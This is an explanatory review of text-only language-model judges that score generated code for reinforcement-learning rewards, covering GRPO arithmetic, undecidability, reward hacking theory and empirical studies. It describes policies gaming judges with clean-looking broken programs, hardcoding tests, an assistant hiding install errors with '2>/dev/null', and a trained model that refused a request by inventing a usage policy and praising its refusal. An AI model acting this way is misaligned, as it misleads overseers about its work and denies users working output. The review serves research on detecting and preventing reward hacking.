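# Text-only judges of generated code: when the reward and the running program disagree, and what this means for specification gaming

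## How a model's reading of code becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a process outside the model gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the answer is a computer program, developers can compute an execution-based reward by running the program, usually against tests with known results. Some training systems instead pass the program's text to a second language model, ask it whether the program does what the task requires, and convert the reply into the reward.

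A language model in this role is a text-only judge: it scores a program by reading it, without running it or seeing its output. The model in training, which writes the programs, is the policy. Runtime behaviour means what a program does when it runs: whether it parses, runs to the end, produces output, and produces the right output. A text-only judge has to infer all of this from the text, and the inference can fail. Take a request for a four-second video of a falling yellow ball, and suppose the policy answers with this Python script:

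```python
import cv2
import numpy as np

height, width = 480, 640
codec = cv2.VideoWriter_fourcc(*"mp4v")
video = cv2.VideoWriter("ball.mp4", codec, 25, (height, width))

for t in range(100):
    frame = np.zeros((height, width, 3), dtype=np.uint8)
    y = int(40 + 0.04 * t * t)
    cv2.circle(frame, (320, y), 20, (0, 255, 255), -1)
    video.write(frame)

video.release()
```

The script loads OpenCV, a library for working with images, and opens a video file. It then draws 100 frames of a yellow disc falling at increasing speed, calls a function to write each one to the file, and closes the file. A text-only judge reads only this code, which matches the request almost word for word. On a typical installation, the script also finishes without an error message and leaves a file called ball.mp4 in the folder. But the file contains no frames, so a video player can't play it.

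The bug is the pair `(height, width)`, because OpenCV expects the width first. According to OpenCV's *Class cv::VideoWriter*, every frame must match the size specified when opening the file, and the write call can return "false" for a frame it cannot use. The script never checks that return value. In the forum thread *why does the cropped video not get saved*, Dan Mašek traced a missing video to the same swap and remarked that such writes fail silently. In *Python, VideoWriter yields empty file (5.7kb), if the video isn't square* (2016), a user got a nearly empty file whenever the frames were not square. The swap has no effect on square frames because their width and height are equal.

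A careful reader, human or model, can catch the swap, but other faults are harder to spot by reading the code. The user in *Unable to open or export written video* declared the size in the right order and got an mp4 file without any errors, but still could not play it.

### From a score to an update

In one step of training, the policy writes several programs for each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ, and the judge scores each program. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely and programs like the low-scoring ones less likely. The next step does the same with new prompts.

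A common rule for turning scores into adjustments is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the policy writes eight programs and the judge gives 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each approved program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected program gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight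 in its formula gives +1.62 and −0.54.

A program gets a larger advantage when it is the only one approved, about +2.65 if the judge approves one program in eight. In the *DeepSeekMath* version with a single score per answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage. If the judge approves the ball script, training therefore reinforces the swapped pair as much as the correct drawing code around it.

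Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for rewards of 0 or 1, the update from one prompt points from the rejected answers towards the approved ones, with a strength set by σ. The update is strongest when the group splits evenly and zero when every answer gets the same reward. For a large set of mathematics problems with known solve rates, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all approved or all rejected.

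If all eight programs crash, an execution-based reward gives eight zeros, and the policy does not change. But if a text-only judge approves two of them, the rewards are those in the example above, with σ = 0.433, and the policy moves towards whatever led the judge to approve those two. GRPO does not guard against this, because it takes the rewards as given. *DeepSeekMath* raised the problem in 2024, noting that training methods fully "TRUST" the reward signal, although even a carefully annotated mathematics dataset had errors in about 20% of its labels.

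### What a program has to get through

"Does it work?" is really several questions in a row, and a program can fail at any of them.

| Stage | A typical failure | In the ball example |
|---|---|---|
| It parses | A missing bracket, or an answer cut off halfway | Python stops before executing a single line |
| Its imports load | The machine lacks a library, or has the wrong version | The script halts at `import cv2` |
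| It runs to the end | An error partway through, or a loop that never finishes | The drawing call gets a fractional coordinate and crashes |
| It writes output | The program finishes and saves nothing | The script draws 100 frames and never opens a file |
| The output is usable | A file exists but no other program can read it | ball.mp4 contains no frames |
| The output is right | A valid file with the wrong content | The video plays, and the ball rises |

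For a given version of the language, the program's text alone determines only the result of the first stage. Whether the imports load depends on what the machine has installed. Later stages can depend on input data, time limits, or the video software underneath the library. Even a judge with perfect knowledge of Python would have to guess at some of these conditions.

Failures can also occur mostly at the later stages. In *SimuScene*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models for Python scripts that animate physical scenes, and then ran the scripts. Of those that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, 99.1% executed, 77.3% rendered a video and 38.0% produced a playable one. A second model watched the videos and judged that only 12.7% of the scripts showed the scene as described. Crashes thus account for less than one of the roughly 87 percentage points of failure, so a developer who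 checked only that Gemini's scripts ran without errors would have learned very little about them. Fewer of the scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini executed (88.1%), but 78.6% produced a playable video. Both models date from 2025, and the percentages for newer ones will differ.

Those figures average over eight attempts at each scene. Researchers often also report Pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Pass@8 on the same task was 37.4%, about three times its average. Success depends on the scorer, so Pass@8 based on a text-only judge measures something different from Pass@8 based on running the code.

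Developers can require programs to pass the early stages by adding an execution gate, a rule that gives zero reward to any program that fails to run or produces no valid output. Wang and colleagues built one into the video-based reward that they later compared with a text-only judge.

### Why developers use judges that only read

Before running generated code, somebody has to write the tests, install the right libraries, and set up a sandbox, an isolated environment where untrusted code can run without doing damage. In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies of language models as judges in software engineering, most of them about generated code. They list this human effort among the drawbacks of test-based scoring, and add that good tests are hard to write for some tasks, such as training an AI model or web scraping (collecting data from websites automatically).

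Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) make a similar case about training in *Aletheia*. Programs with test cases are scarce even in curated collections of competition problems, and writing tests by hand does not scale. Automatic test generators can fill part of the gap, but they often miss cases and have trouble with open-ended tasks. Ready-made environments are also hard to provide for compiled languages that lack a mature package manager.

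Reading code can also reveal things that running it does not. A test suite doesn't measure whether code is readable or follows a project's conventions, and a program can pass every test while failing on inputs nobody thought to include. He and colleagues list readability and usefulness among the qualities that once needed a human reviewer and that a language model can assess.

Judging code by reading it can also save time. *CodeScaler* (2026) presents a scoring model that needs no test cases. It picked the best of several finished programs about as well as unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program) did, with a tenth of the delay. Reading still takes time because the judge is itself a language model. Venkatkrishna and colleagues report that scoring one program this way takes roughly 300 milliseconds, while checking an answer against a stored key takes less than one. Reading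 saves the most time when the alternative is to run a slow program or to build an environment first.

The simplest kind of text-only judge is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model given written instructions. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) uses one to rate code for web applications on criteria that include runnable code, valid syntax and correct imports, and the rating is one component of a training reward. These criteria cover the first three stages in the table, and the judge has to assess them from the text.

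A trained reward model, by contrast, has learned to score code from examples, and its quality depends on where those examples came from. Venkatkrishna and colleagues ran candidate programs against tests, grouped them into lists of two to five with exactly one fully correct program in each, and rewarded the model for picking that program. Running the code was part of preparing the training data, but the trained model scores code only by reading it. Other developers train on human opinion. One family of scoring models, described by He and colleagues, learned from more than five million human judgments, some of them about whether code was correct or buggy.

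Either sort of judge may also receive a reference solution, a program that already does the task. The judge can then compare two texts instead of working out what the generated program would do. For the ball script, a reference containing `(width, height)` would show the judge the right order beside the wrong one. A reference helps less when a valid answer solves the task differently, and the judge may then reward resemblance to the reference. In their review, He and colleagues treat the reference as an optional input, and many systems do without it. Some of the judges they review can execute code while assessing it, so those judges are not text-only.

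### Wrong verdicts and gamed ones

A false acceptance occurs when the judge approves a program that fails the task, such as the ball script. A false rejection occurs when the judge rejects a program that does the task, perhaps because the judge mistakes a real but unfamiliar library function for an invented one.

False rejections let no bad code through, but in training they push the policy away from programs that worked. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, in which a crude answer checker marks "1/2" wrong because the stored answer is "0.5". The model then learns to match what the checker accepts, and every such mistake is "a wrong gradient", an adjustment in the wrong direction. False rejections and false approvals can occur in the same group. If two of eight programs work, and the judge approves one of those and one broken program, the broken program gets +1.73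 and the rejected working program gets −0.58.

The judge's score is a proxy reward, a number used in training as a stand-in for what the designer wants. When someone asks for a video of a falling ball, the judge's "yes" stands in for a video that shows one. A test result is also a proxy, though often a closer one. True performance is how well the program does what the designer wants, measured independently of the proxy. For the falling ball, that means playing the file and looking. Proxy reward and true performance can rise together for a long time. Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the proxy reward after true performance has begun to fall, for example if the judge approved more and more programs while fewer and fewer of the videos played.

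Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended result. For example, a coding assistant told to get rid of all failing tests can delete the tests, which satisfies the instruction literally but doesn't fix the software. This can happen even when no training is taking place.

Specification gaming is called reward hacking when the stated objective is a training reward. The standard example in code is hardcoding, where the policy writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers but solves nothing else. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) checks for hardcoding by prompting a language model to judge whether the code solves the problem in general or cheats. Reading the code has an advantage over running the tests here, because a hardcoded program passes its tests but the trick is visible in the code.

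The ball script is harder to classify. One swapped pair of numbers that one judge misses looks like an ordinary mistake followed by a measurement error. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as the policy exploiting biases, artifacts or loopholes in the reward function to score highly without improving on the true objective. If training kept rewarding such scripts until they replaced the ones that work, the policy would clearly be scoring highly without improving on the true objective. Whether it would also be exploiting the reward function depends on what "exploiting" requires of a policy that never receives information about whether its programs ran.

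## What theory says about judging programs without running them

A judge that reads the ball script has to predict what the script will do, and no procedure can make such predictions correctly for every program. Alan Turing proved this in 1936 for a basic question, now called the halting problem, of whether a program ever finishes. If a judge always answered that question correctly, a programmer could write a program that contains a copy of the judge, runs the copy on the program's own text, and does the opposite of the verdict, stopping if the verdict is "runs forever" and looping forever if the verdict is "stops". Either verdict would be wrong for this program, so no such judge can exist.

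Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends the result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. "Saves a playable video" is a semantic property, while "contains the word VideoWriter" is not, because it can be checked by searching the text.

A language model that must answer within a fixed number of tokens is a procedure in Turing's sense, so both theorems apply to it. Any text-only judge therefore gets infinitely many programs wrong. If the list of errors were finite, a developer could correct them by hand and have a perfect judge, which the theorems rule out. But neither theorem estimates how often the judge errs on the programs that a policy actually writes. The theorems also don't fix the direction of the errors, since a judge that rejects everything never makes a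 false acceptance.

### Why the halting problem explains little

Neither theorem applies to parsing, because parsing concerns only the text. Python's parser can determine in finite time whether any text is valid Python, so a judge that approves a script with a missing bracket has failed at a solvable problem.

A time limit removes most of the remaining difficulty. If a training system gives each program 60 seconds on a fixed machine with fixed input, it only needs to determine whether the program finishes in that time, which it can do by running it. Without a limit, running a program would have the same weakness as reading it, since nobody can tell by watching an unfinished program whether it will ever stop.

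The limit doesn't make reading easy, because the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result about computing time, implies that no general method can predict the outcome of every long run with much less work than the run itself. But many of the programs people ask for have shortcuts. The ball script fills in about 92 million colour values over its 100 frames, and a reader can skip nearly all of that work by noticing that a loop repeats one simple step 100 times.

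Language models have become good at judging whether particular programs finish. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave models 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition and asked whether each one finishes on every possible input. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.98 on the programs that finish and 0.97 on those that can run forever. The older GPT-4o scored 0.73 and 0.49. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. *CWM* (2025), which describes a code model, reports a similar test that the model's developers expected to be hard because the problem is undecidable. Their model and its competitor Qwen3 both reached about 94% when they could reason before answering.

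Sultan and colleagues also required a proof for every verdict of "can run forever": a graph of an endless path through the program. When GPT-5's verdict was right, its proof passed an automatic check only 41% of the time. A training judge gives only the verdict, so nobody would see that the argument behind it was unsound. In the same study, accuracy fell as programs got longer.

Endless loops are rare among the failures that matter here. In tests by Wang and colleagues, nearly all of Gemini's animation scripts executed, whether or not they produced a playable video. A judge that misses a swapped pair of numbers or a call to a function that doesn't exist has misread an ordinary program, and undecidability doesn't explain the mistake.

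### One program on two machines

Even a judge that reads code perfectly faces a more practical limit, because whether a program works can depend on the machine it runs on. With its size pair corrected, the ball script will produce a playable file only if the machine's video software includes an encoder for the format the script specifies. The script also saves to the current folder, which fails if the program has no permission to write there. If it saved to `results/ball.mp4` instead, a folder called "results" would also have to exist already.

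Library versions have the same effect. For years, Python programmers wrote `np.int` for whole numbers in NumPy, the standard library for numerical work. Version 1.23 accepts the name with a warning, but version 1.24 removed it, so the same script can run under 1.23 and stop with an error under 1.24.

The script's text therefore doesn't determine whether it works. A judge that receives only the text must give the same verdict for both machines, so whether it approves or rejects the script, it is wrong about one of them. If a program works on 70% of the machines where people might run it, any fixed verdict is wrong for at least 30% of them, however well the judge reasons.

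Developers can narrow the gap by telling the judge which versions, folders and encoders the machine has, though the judge still has to work out the consequences. It may also lack information about a library version released after its training. If the policy learned from the same outdated code, its obsolete calls are likely to look familiar to the judge.

The problem affects a large share of real software. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) notes that code without external dependencies is very rare outside benchmarks. It gives this as a reason to train models that score code by reading it, since test-based rewards require code that runs on its own. But the same dependencies also make reading less reliable. The paper notes that static analysers, which inspect code without running it, miss security flaws that can be detected only with knowledge of the dependencies or the running program.

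Running a program shows only whether it works on the machine that ran it. An execution-based reward measures behaviour in the training sandbox, so a policy could learn to write code that works only with the sandbox's version of NumPy. From here on, "the program works" means that it works on a specified machine.

### Expected reward under an imperfect judge

Let q be the share of the policy's programs that work, s the share of working programs that the judge approves, and f the share of failing programs that it approves. An approved program earns a reward of 1 and a rejected program earns 0. A program picked at random has probability qs of working and getting approval, and probability (1 − q)f of failing and getting approval anyway. The expected reward is the sum of the two:

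R = qs + (1 − q)f

In a hypothetical example, half of the programs work, and the judge approves 80% of the working ones and 60% of the failing ones, so R = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. The table shows the effect of a few changes in the policy.

| Change in the policy | q | s | f | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| More programs work | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
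| Failing programs read better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Fewer programs work, and failing ones read better | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.74 |

Raising q by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the reward, and raising f by 0.1 adds 0.05. In general, the reward rises by s − f per unit of q and by 1 − q per unit of f. The closer the judge's two approval rates, s and f, are to each other, the less the policy gains from writing programs that work. The policy gains most from making failing programs more acceptable to the judge when most programs fail, as they do early in training on a hard task.

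The formula doesn't account for the fact that equal steps of 0.1 may not be equally easy for the policy. Getting more programs to work could require a skill the policy lacks, or just a one-word correction it already makes in some of its answers. Raising f requires the policy to come across something the judge overlooks. So the 0.05 shows only that the reward doesn't discourage training from going in that direction, not that it will.

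The policy can change f even if the judge stays the same, because f is an average over the failing programs the policy writes. Suppose half of them read cleanly but don't run, for instance because they call a library function that doesn't exist, and the judge approves 90% of these. The other half run but contain errors visible in the text, and the judge approves 30%. The average is 0.6. If the policy shifts until two-thirds of its failing programs are the kind that read cleanly, f rises to 0.7.

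On average, the judge approves working programs more often than failing ones, 80% against 60%, but it approves clean-looking broken programs even more often. If a tenth of all the policy's programs change from working to broken but clean-looking, the reward rises from 0.70 to 0.71 while the share of working programs falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a reward of this form does under GRPO. The average advantage of a working program exceeds that of a failing one by

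(s − f) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(R(1 − R)). In the example this is 0.2/0.458 ≈ 0.44, compared with 2 for a perfect judge and the same policy, so the push towards working programs is a little over a fifth as strong. If s is larger than f, the model of training predicts that failing programs eventually die out, and the judge's errors only slow this down. If s equals f, the policy drifts. If s is smaller than f, failing programs take over.

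To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python and randomly flipped the test results at chosen rates. As predicted, accuracy rose when s − f was positive and fell when it was negative. But false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, lists the final scores for s − f = 0.3: 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 with no errors.

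An experiment with errors that were not planted had the same result. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on programming tasks whose weak tests accepted some wrong programs. These false acceptances raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but the share of accepted programs that were wrong did not increase.

The prediction depends on the rates s and f staying fixed, or at least keeping the same order. Random flips guarantee this because they don't depend on how a program is written. A language model's errors do depend on what it reads, so a policy that writes more broken programs that look clean can change both rates. The formula from Rad and colleagues still gives the direction in which training pushes the policy at any one moment, but it no longer determines where training ends.

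### What an execution gate changes

In the formula, an execution gate sets the approval rate to zero for programs that do not run. In the example, approval of the clean-looking broken programs drops from 90% to zero while approval of the other failing programs stays at 30%, so f falls from 0.6 to 0.15.

Raising q then earns more than raising f, which reverses the earlier order. An increase of 0.1 in q now adds 0.065 to the reward, while the same increase in f still adds 0.05. The policy can also no longer gain by replacing working programs with clean-looking broken ones, because the broken ones earn nothing.

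How much a gate helps depends on which failing programs the judge was accepting. If the figures had been reversed, with the judge approving 30% of the programs that don't run and 90% of those that run but do the wrong thing, the gate would have lowered f only to 0.45. The policy would still have had a higher-reward alternative to writing working code. A gate can also lower s if its machine lacks a library that a working program needs.

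### Ignoring a fault and rewarding it

A judge that approves everything might seem the most dangerous sort, but under GRPO it teaches nothing. A group of eight approvals gives no push, just as eight zeros give none, whether the programs all work or all crash. Each reward equals the mean, so each advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is 0 too, and implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.)

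Groups in which the judge approves every program quickly become more common as its approval rate rises. If its verdicts within a group are independent, about 6% of groups of eight are approved unanimously when it approves 70% of programs, 66% when it approves 95%, and 92% when it approves 99%. Some training methods discard these groups. In a remaining group with one rejection and seven approvals, the rejected program gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, so the few programs that the judge still rejects determine what the policy learns. If those rejections fall on working and broken programs alike, the policy learns nothing useful from them.

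A judge can therefore fail to discourage a fault without rewarding it. Suppose some of the policy's scripts for one prompt contain the swapped width and height and others don't. If the judge approves both kinds at the same rate, the reward doesn't make the swap more or less common, though its frequency can still change by chance or as a by-product of other changes in the policy. If the judge approves scripts with the swap more often than scripts without it, training makes the swap more common.

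This can happen even if the judge never detects the swap. Suppose the judge approves elaborate animations, with shadows and bounces, more often than simple ones, and elaborate scripts also break more often because they call more functions. Broken scripts then have a higher approval rate than working ones, and training reinforces the faults along with the shadows and bounces. GRPO makes this easier because its basic form gives every token of an approved answer the same advantage.

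Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced both outcomes on purpose. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a normally accurate checker with a planted error. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the sum correctly, although its accuracy stopped improving too early. In another run, the checker accepted any answer containing "python". The model began to write Python-like code, which was never run, followed by an invented output, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi give the accuracy as 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

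The harm came from the style of answer that came with the word "python", since the word itself doesn't make a sum wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in these experiments followed the average advantage of answers with the trigger multiplied by their initial frequency. When the checker accepted the trigger only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

A third run came close to universal approval. The checker accepted wrong answers near enough to the right one, and after about 50 steps it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. Accuracy stalled below the level an accurate checker would have allowed, but it did not collapse. Consistent false rejections, such as rejecting correct answers in a certain format, only delayed learning, because the model found another format.

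Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's error rate before training is a poor predictor of the result. Their task was arithmetic and the errors were planted, so the percentages don't carry over to code, but the method of comparison does. To find out whether a judge rewards a fault, a researcher needs to compare the judge's approval rates for programs with and without the fault, written by the same policy for the same prompts. Showing that the judge overlooks many faults isn't enough, because it may approve sound programs even more often.

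### When a proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward "hackable" if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The last row of the invented table is an example, with fewer working programs and a higher reward. The paper also proves that, if every possible policy is available, a proxy is not hackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

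A text-only judge can be hackable even if it always scores working programs above failing ones. Suppose it gives 0.8 to every working program, 0.5 to some failing programs and 0.1 to others. A policy could replace a tenth of its output, all working programs, with failing programs that score 0.1, which lowers the average reward by 0.07. It could also raise the score of another three-tenths from 0.1 to 0.5 by replacing those failing programs with different failing ones, which adds 0.12. The average reward then rises by 0.05 although fewer programs work. To be unhackable and still useful, a judge must approve all working programs at one rate and all failing programs at one lower rate. Random errors have exactly this form, which is why the analysis by Rad and colleagues gives such a mild result.

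The theorem assumes a finite set of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Writing a program of limited length, one token at a time, meets both conditions. The theorem's assumption about policies fits less well, because a neural network has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are possible partial programs and so can't represent every policy. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the policies a network can represent. Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies with some variety, such as ten saved versions of a model, some useful proxy is not hackable, but they do not claim that a given judge would be that proxy.

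Every realistic judge of code and every test suite with a gap is hackable by this definition, so the result can't help a developer choose between a judge and a test suite. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never reach the policies in question.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is easier to apply to a training run. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on programs from a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The judge in the invented example qualifies as a proxy because its approval has a correlation of about 0.22 with whether the program works. If training with this judge lowers the share of working programs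 from 50% to 40%, the model has hacked the reward by this definition. If the share rises only to 55%, it has not, even if a better judge would have raised it to 80%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in a proof and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

### What the reward cannot reveal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies whether an agent can notice that its reward is unreliable and compensate, as a policy might try to do with an unreliable judge. In the paper's model, each situation has a true reward, and a corruption function changes it into the reward the agent observes. If there are no limits on the corruption, no agent can do well in all cases. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which good and bad are swapped and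 the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. Whatever the agent does, it does badly in one of the two worlds.

A judge that approves only working programs and a judge that approves only broken ones could produce identical rewards for the same set of programs. An agent could not tell the two judges apart from the rewards alone, and GRPO has no step for doing so. A developer who watches only the reward curve could not tell them apart either.

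Limiting the corruption may not help much. Everitt and colleagues constructed cases in which only two situations are corrupt and most of the others offer a fair reward. Even an agent that knows this ends up with nearly the worst possible result, because it settles in the situation that looks best, which may be corrupt. These are worst cases built for a proof, and they don't show how often a real judge would cause such a failure.

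Their positive result is more useful for code. An agent can learn the true reward in finite time if it can check each situation from somewhere known to be free of corruption. Running a program is such a check on whether it runs, because how clean the code looks has no effect on the Python interpreter. Many independent observers can replace the reliable one if each situation has more than twice as many observers as could be corrupt. A panel of language models is a weak substitute because its members tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges amounted to about two independent votes.

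*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who compares two attempts at a task but sees only part of what happened, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. The person tends to pick the attempt with the better expected outcome given that guess, and is more likely to do so when the difference is larger. Training on these comparisons favours whatever looks best to the person.

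Their main example is an assistant that installs graphics software. It can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards error messages, so the log doesn't show when the installation fails. A person who takes a log without errors as a good sign will prefer the attempt that hid them, and the assistant learns to hide errors. It learns not to if the person is suspicious enough. In simulations, the behaviour changed at the calculated level of suspicion.

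The general theorem compares the policy that looks best to the evaluator with the policy that is best. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, and events fully determine what the evaluator sees, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of two behaviours. One is "deceptive inflation", in which the evaluator overrates the policy more than it would overrate the best one, and the policy benefits. The other is "overjustification", in which the policy loses some real performance in exchange for being underrated less. "Deceptive" describes these measurements and doesn't imply intent.

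A text-only judge fits this picture quite well because it sees the program's text but not the run. The theorem holds however the evaluator guesses, so it also covers a judge that misreads code. Inflation would mean more broken programs that read as if they worked. Overjustification might mean that the policy chooses a slow, heavily commented method because the judge can't follow a better one and rejects it.

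The theorem fits this setting only partly. It describes the end point of training with unlimited comparisons, while real training stops early and a judge that scores programs one at a time gives scores instead of comparisons. Deceptive inflation is also defined relative to the best possible policy, not the model before training, so a policy could show it and still write more working programs than it did at the start.

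Knowing exactly what the evaluator can see doesn't always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues proved that different true goals can produce identical feedback, in which case no learning method can tell them apart without further assumptions. Accounting for the evaluator's limited view led to the best policy in three of their four test cases. They also suggest combining many easy evaluations based on partial information with a few more demanding ones based on full information. For code, that would mean running some of the programs.

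### How overoptimisation develops

None of these theorems describes what happens during training, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it. Its experiments are now mainly of historical interest, though they still supply the standard picture. Collecting human ratings throughout training was too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. The researchers trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, using 100,000 pairs of answers it had labelled. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

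The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). Beyond that point, further training makes the answers worse. If α is three times β, for example, the peak is at d ≈ 7.4. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so a later and higher peak. The size of the model being trained had little effect on where the peak was.

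Gao and colleagues also showed that if the proxy score is the gold score plus well-behaved, independent random error, selecting for a high proxy score still raises the gold score, but by less than expected. This agrees with the later result for random errors under GRPO. A fall in the gold score therefore means that the errors depend on the answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits training methods that have no separate reward model. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the amount of data used to train the proxy, which a developer would want to know before collecting that data.

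Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models and general writing tasks. Training with judges that scored answers immediately produced the familiar pattern of a rising training reward and a falling gold score. Training with judges that reasoned first produced high gold scores, but the answers were worthless. One trained model refused the request, invented a usage policy that forbade it, and added an assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge, itself a language model, gave this response a high score. The two kinds of judge had differed much less on the fixed test beforehand than they did in training.

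These experiments make it plausible that, with a text-only judge of code, the share of working programs could rise for a while and then fall while the judge's approval keeps rising. They can't be used to predict when the fall would start, because α and β were fitted to a particular set of models and tasks, and none of the tasks involved running a program. They also give a reason to measure true performance by running the programs rather than by asking a stronger model to read them, since the stronger model may miss the same faults as the judge.

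No theory yet joins these pieces. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field. The analysis of GRPO covers random errors, but nobody has extended it to false acceptances that a policy can learn to produce. For now, researchers have to find out by experiment whether a particular judge slows, stalls or reverses training.

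## Judges compared with execution on fixed sets of programs

The simplest experiment on a judge involves no training. Researchers collect programs, run them on tests to see which ones work, and then show the judge only the text of each program and its task. Comparing the verdicts with the test results gives the judge's false acceptance rate, f in the formula for expected reward, and its false rejection rate, 1 − s.

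These two papers use "false positive" for opposite errors. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), it means that a judge approved a failing program, which is a false acceptance. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) treats judging as a search for bugs, so its false positives are bugs reported in sound programs, which are false rejections.

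The tests can also be wrong. Crupi and colleagues started with 460 problems from CoderEval, a set of Java and Python tasks with tests. They dropped 86 of them, 59 because the reference solution failed its own tests and 27 because an empty or dummy function passed.

### How often judges are wrong

Crupi and colleagues asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, most of them written by the same eight models. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, approved 72% of the working Java functions and 50% of the failing ones. In Python, it approved 46% of the working functions and 35% of the failing ones. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, approved 82% of the working Java functions and 79% of the failing ones, so its approval barely distinguished working functions from failing ones.

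To find out why, the researchers read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each judge. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge overlooked wrong behaviour, such as omitting a check for empty values when the description explicitly asked for one. In 32% the judge lacked context from the surrounding project, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. The sample gives all eight judges equal weight, including several that did little better than chance, so these percentages may not describe GPT-4-turbo. The most common cause of false rejections (33%) was hallucination, where the judge criticised statements that were not in the function or said the code missed a requirement that it met.

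Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that LLM judges rejected correct code far more often than they approved buggy code. They paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of over 700 tasks. The tasks came from the public collections HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short Python exercises, and QuixBugs, which contains small algorithms with known defects. When asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval solutions and approved 2.4% of the buggy ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP solutions and approved 6.6% of the buggy ones. Some judges made both errors about equally often, but only on QuixBugs.

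The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations the judges gave for false rejections by type. In 48.2%, the judge claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it, and in 14.1% it enforced a requirement that wasn't in the task. Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a benchmark's official solution can follow one of several reasonable readings of a vague description.

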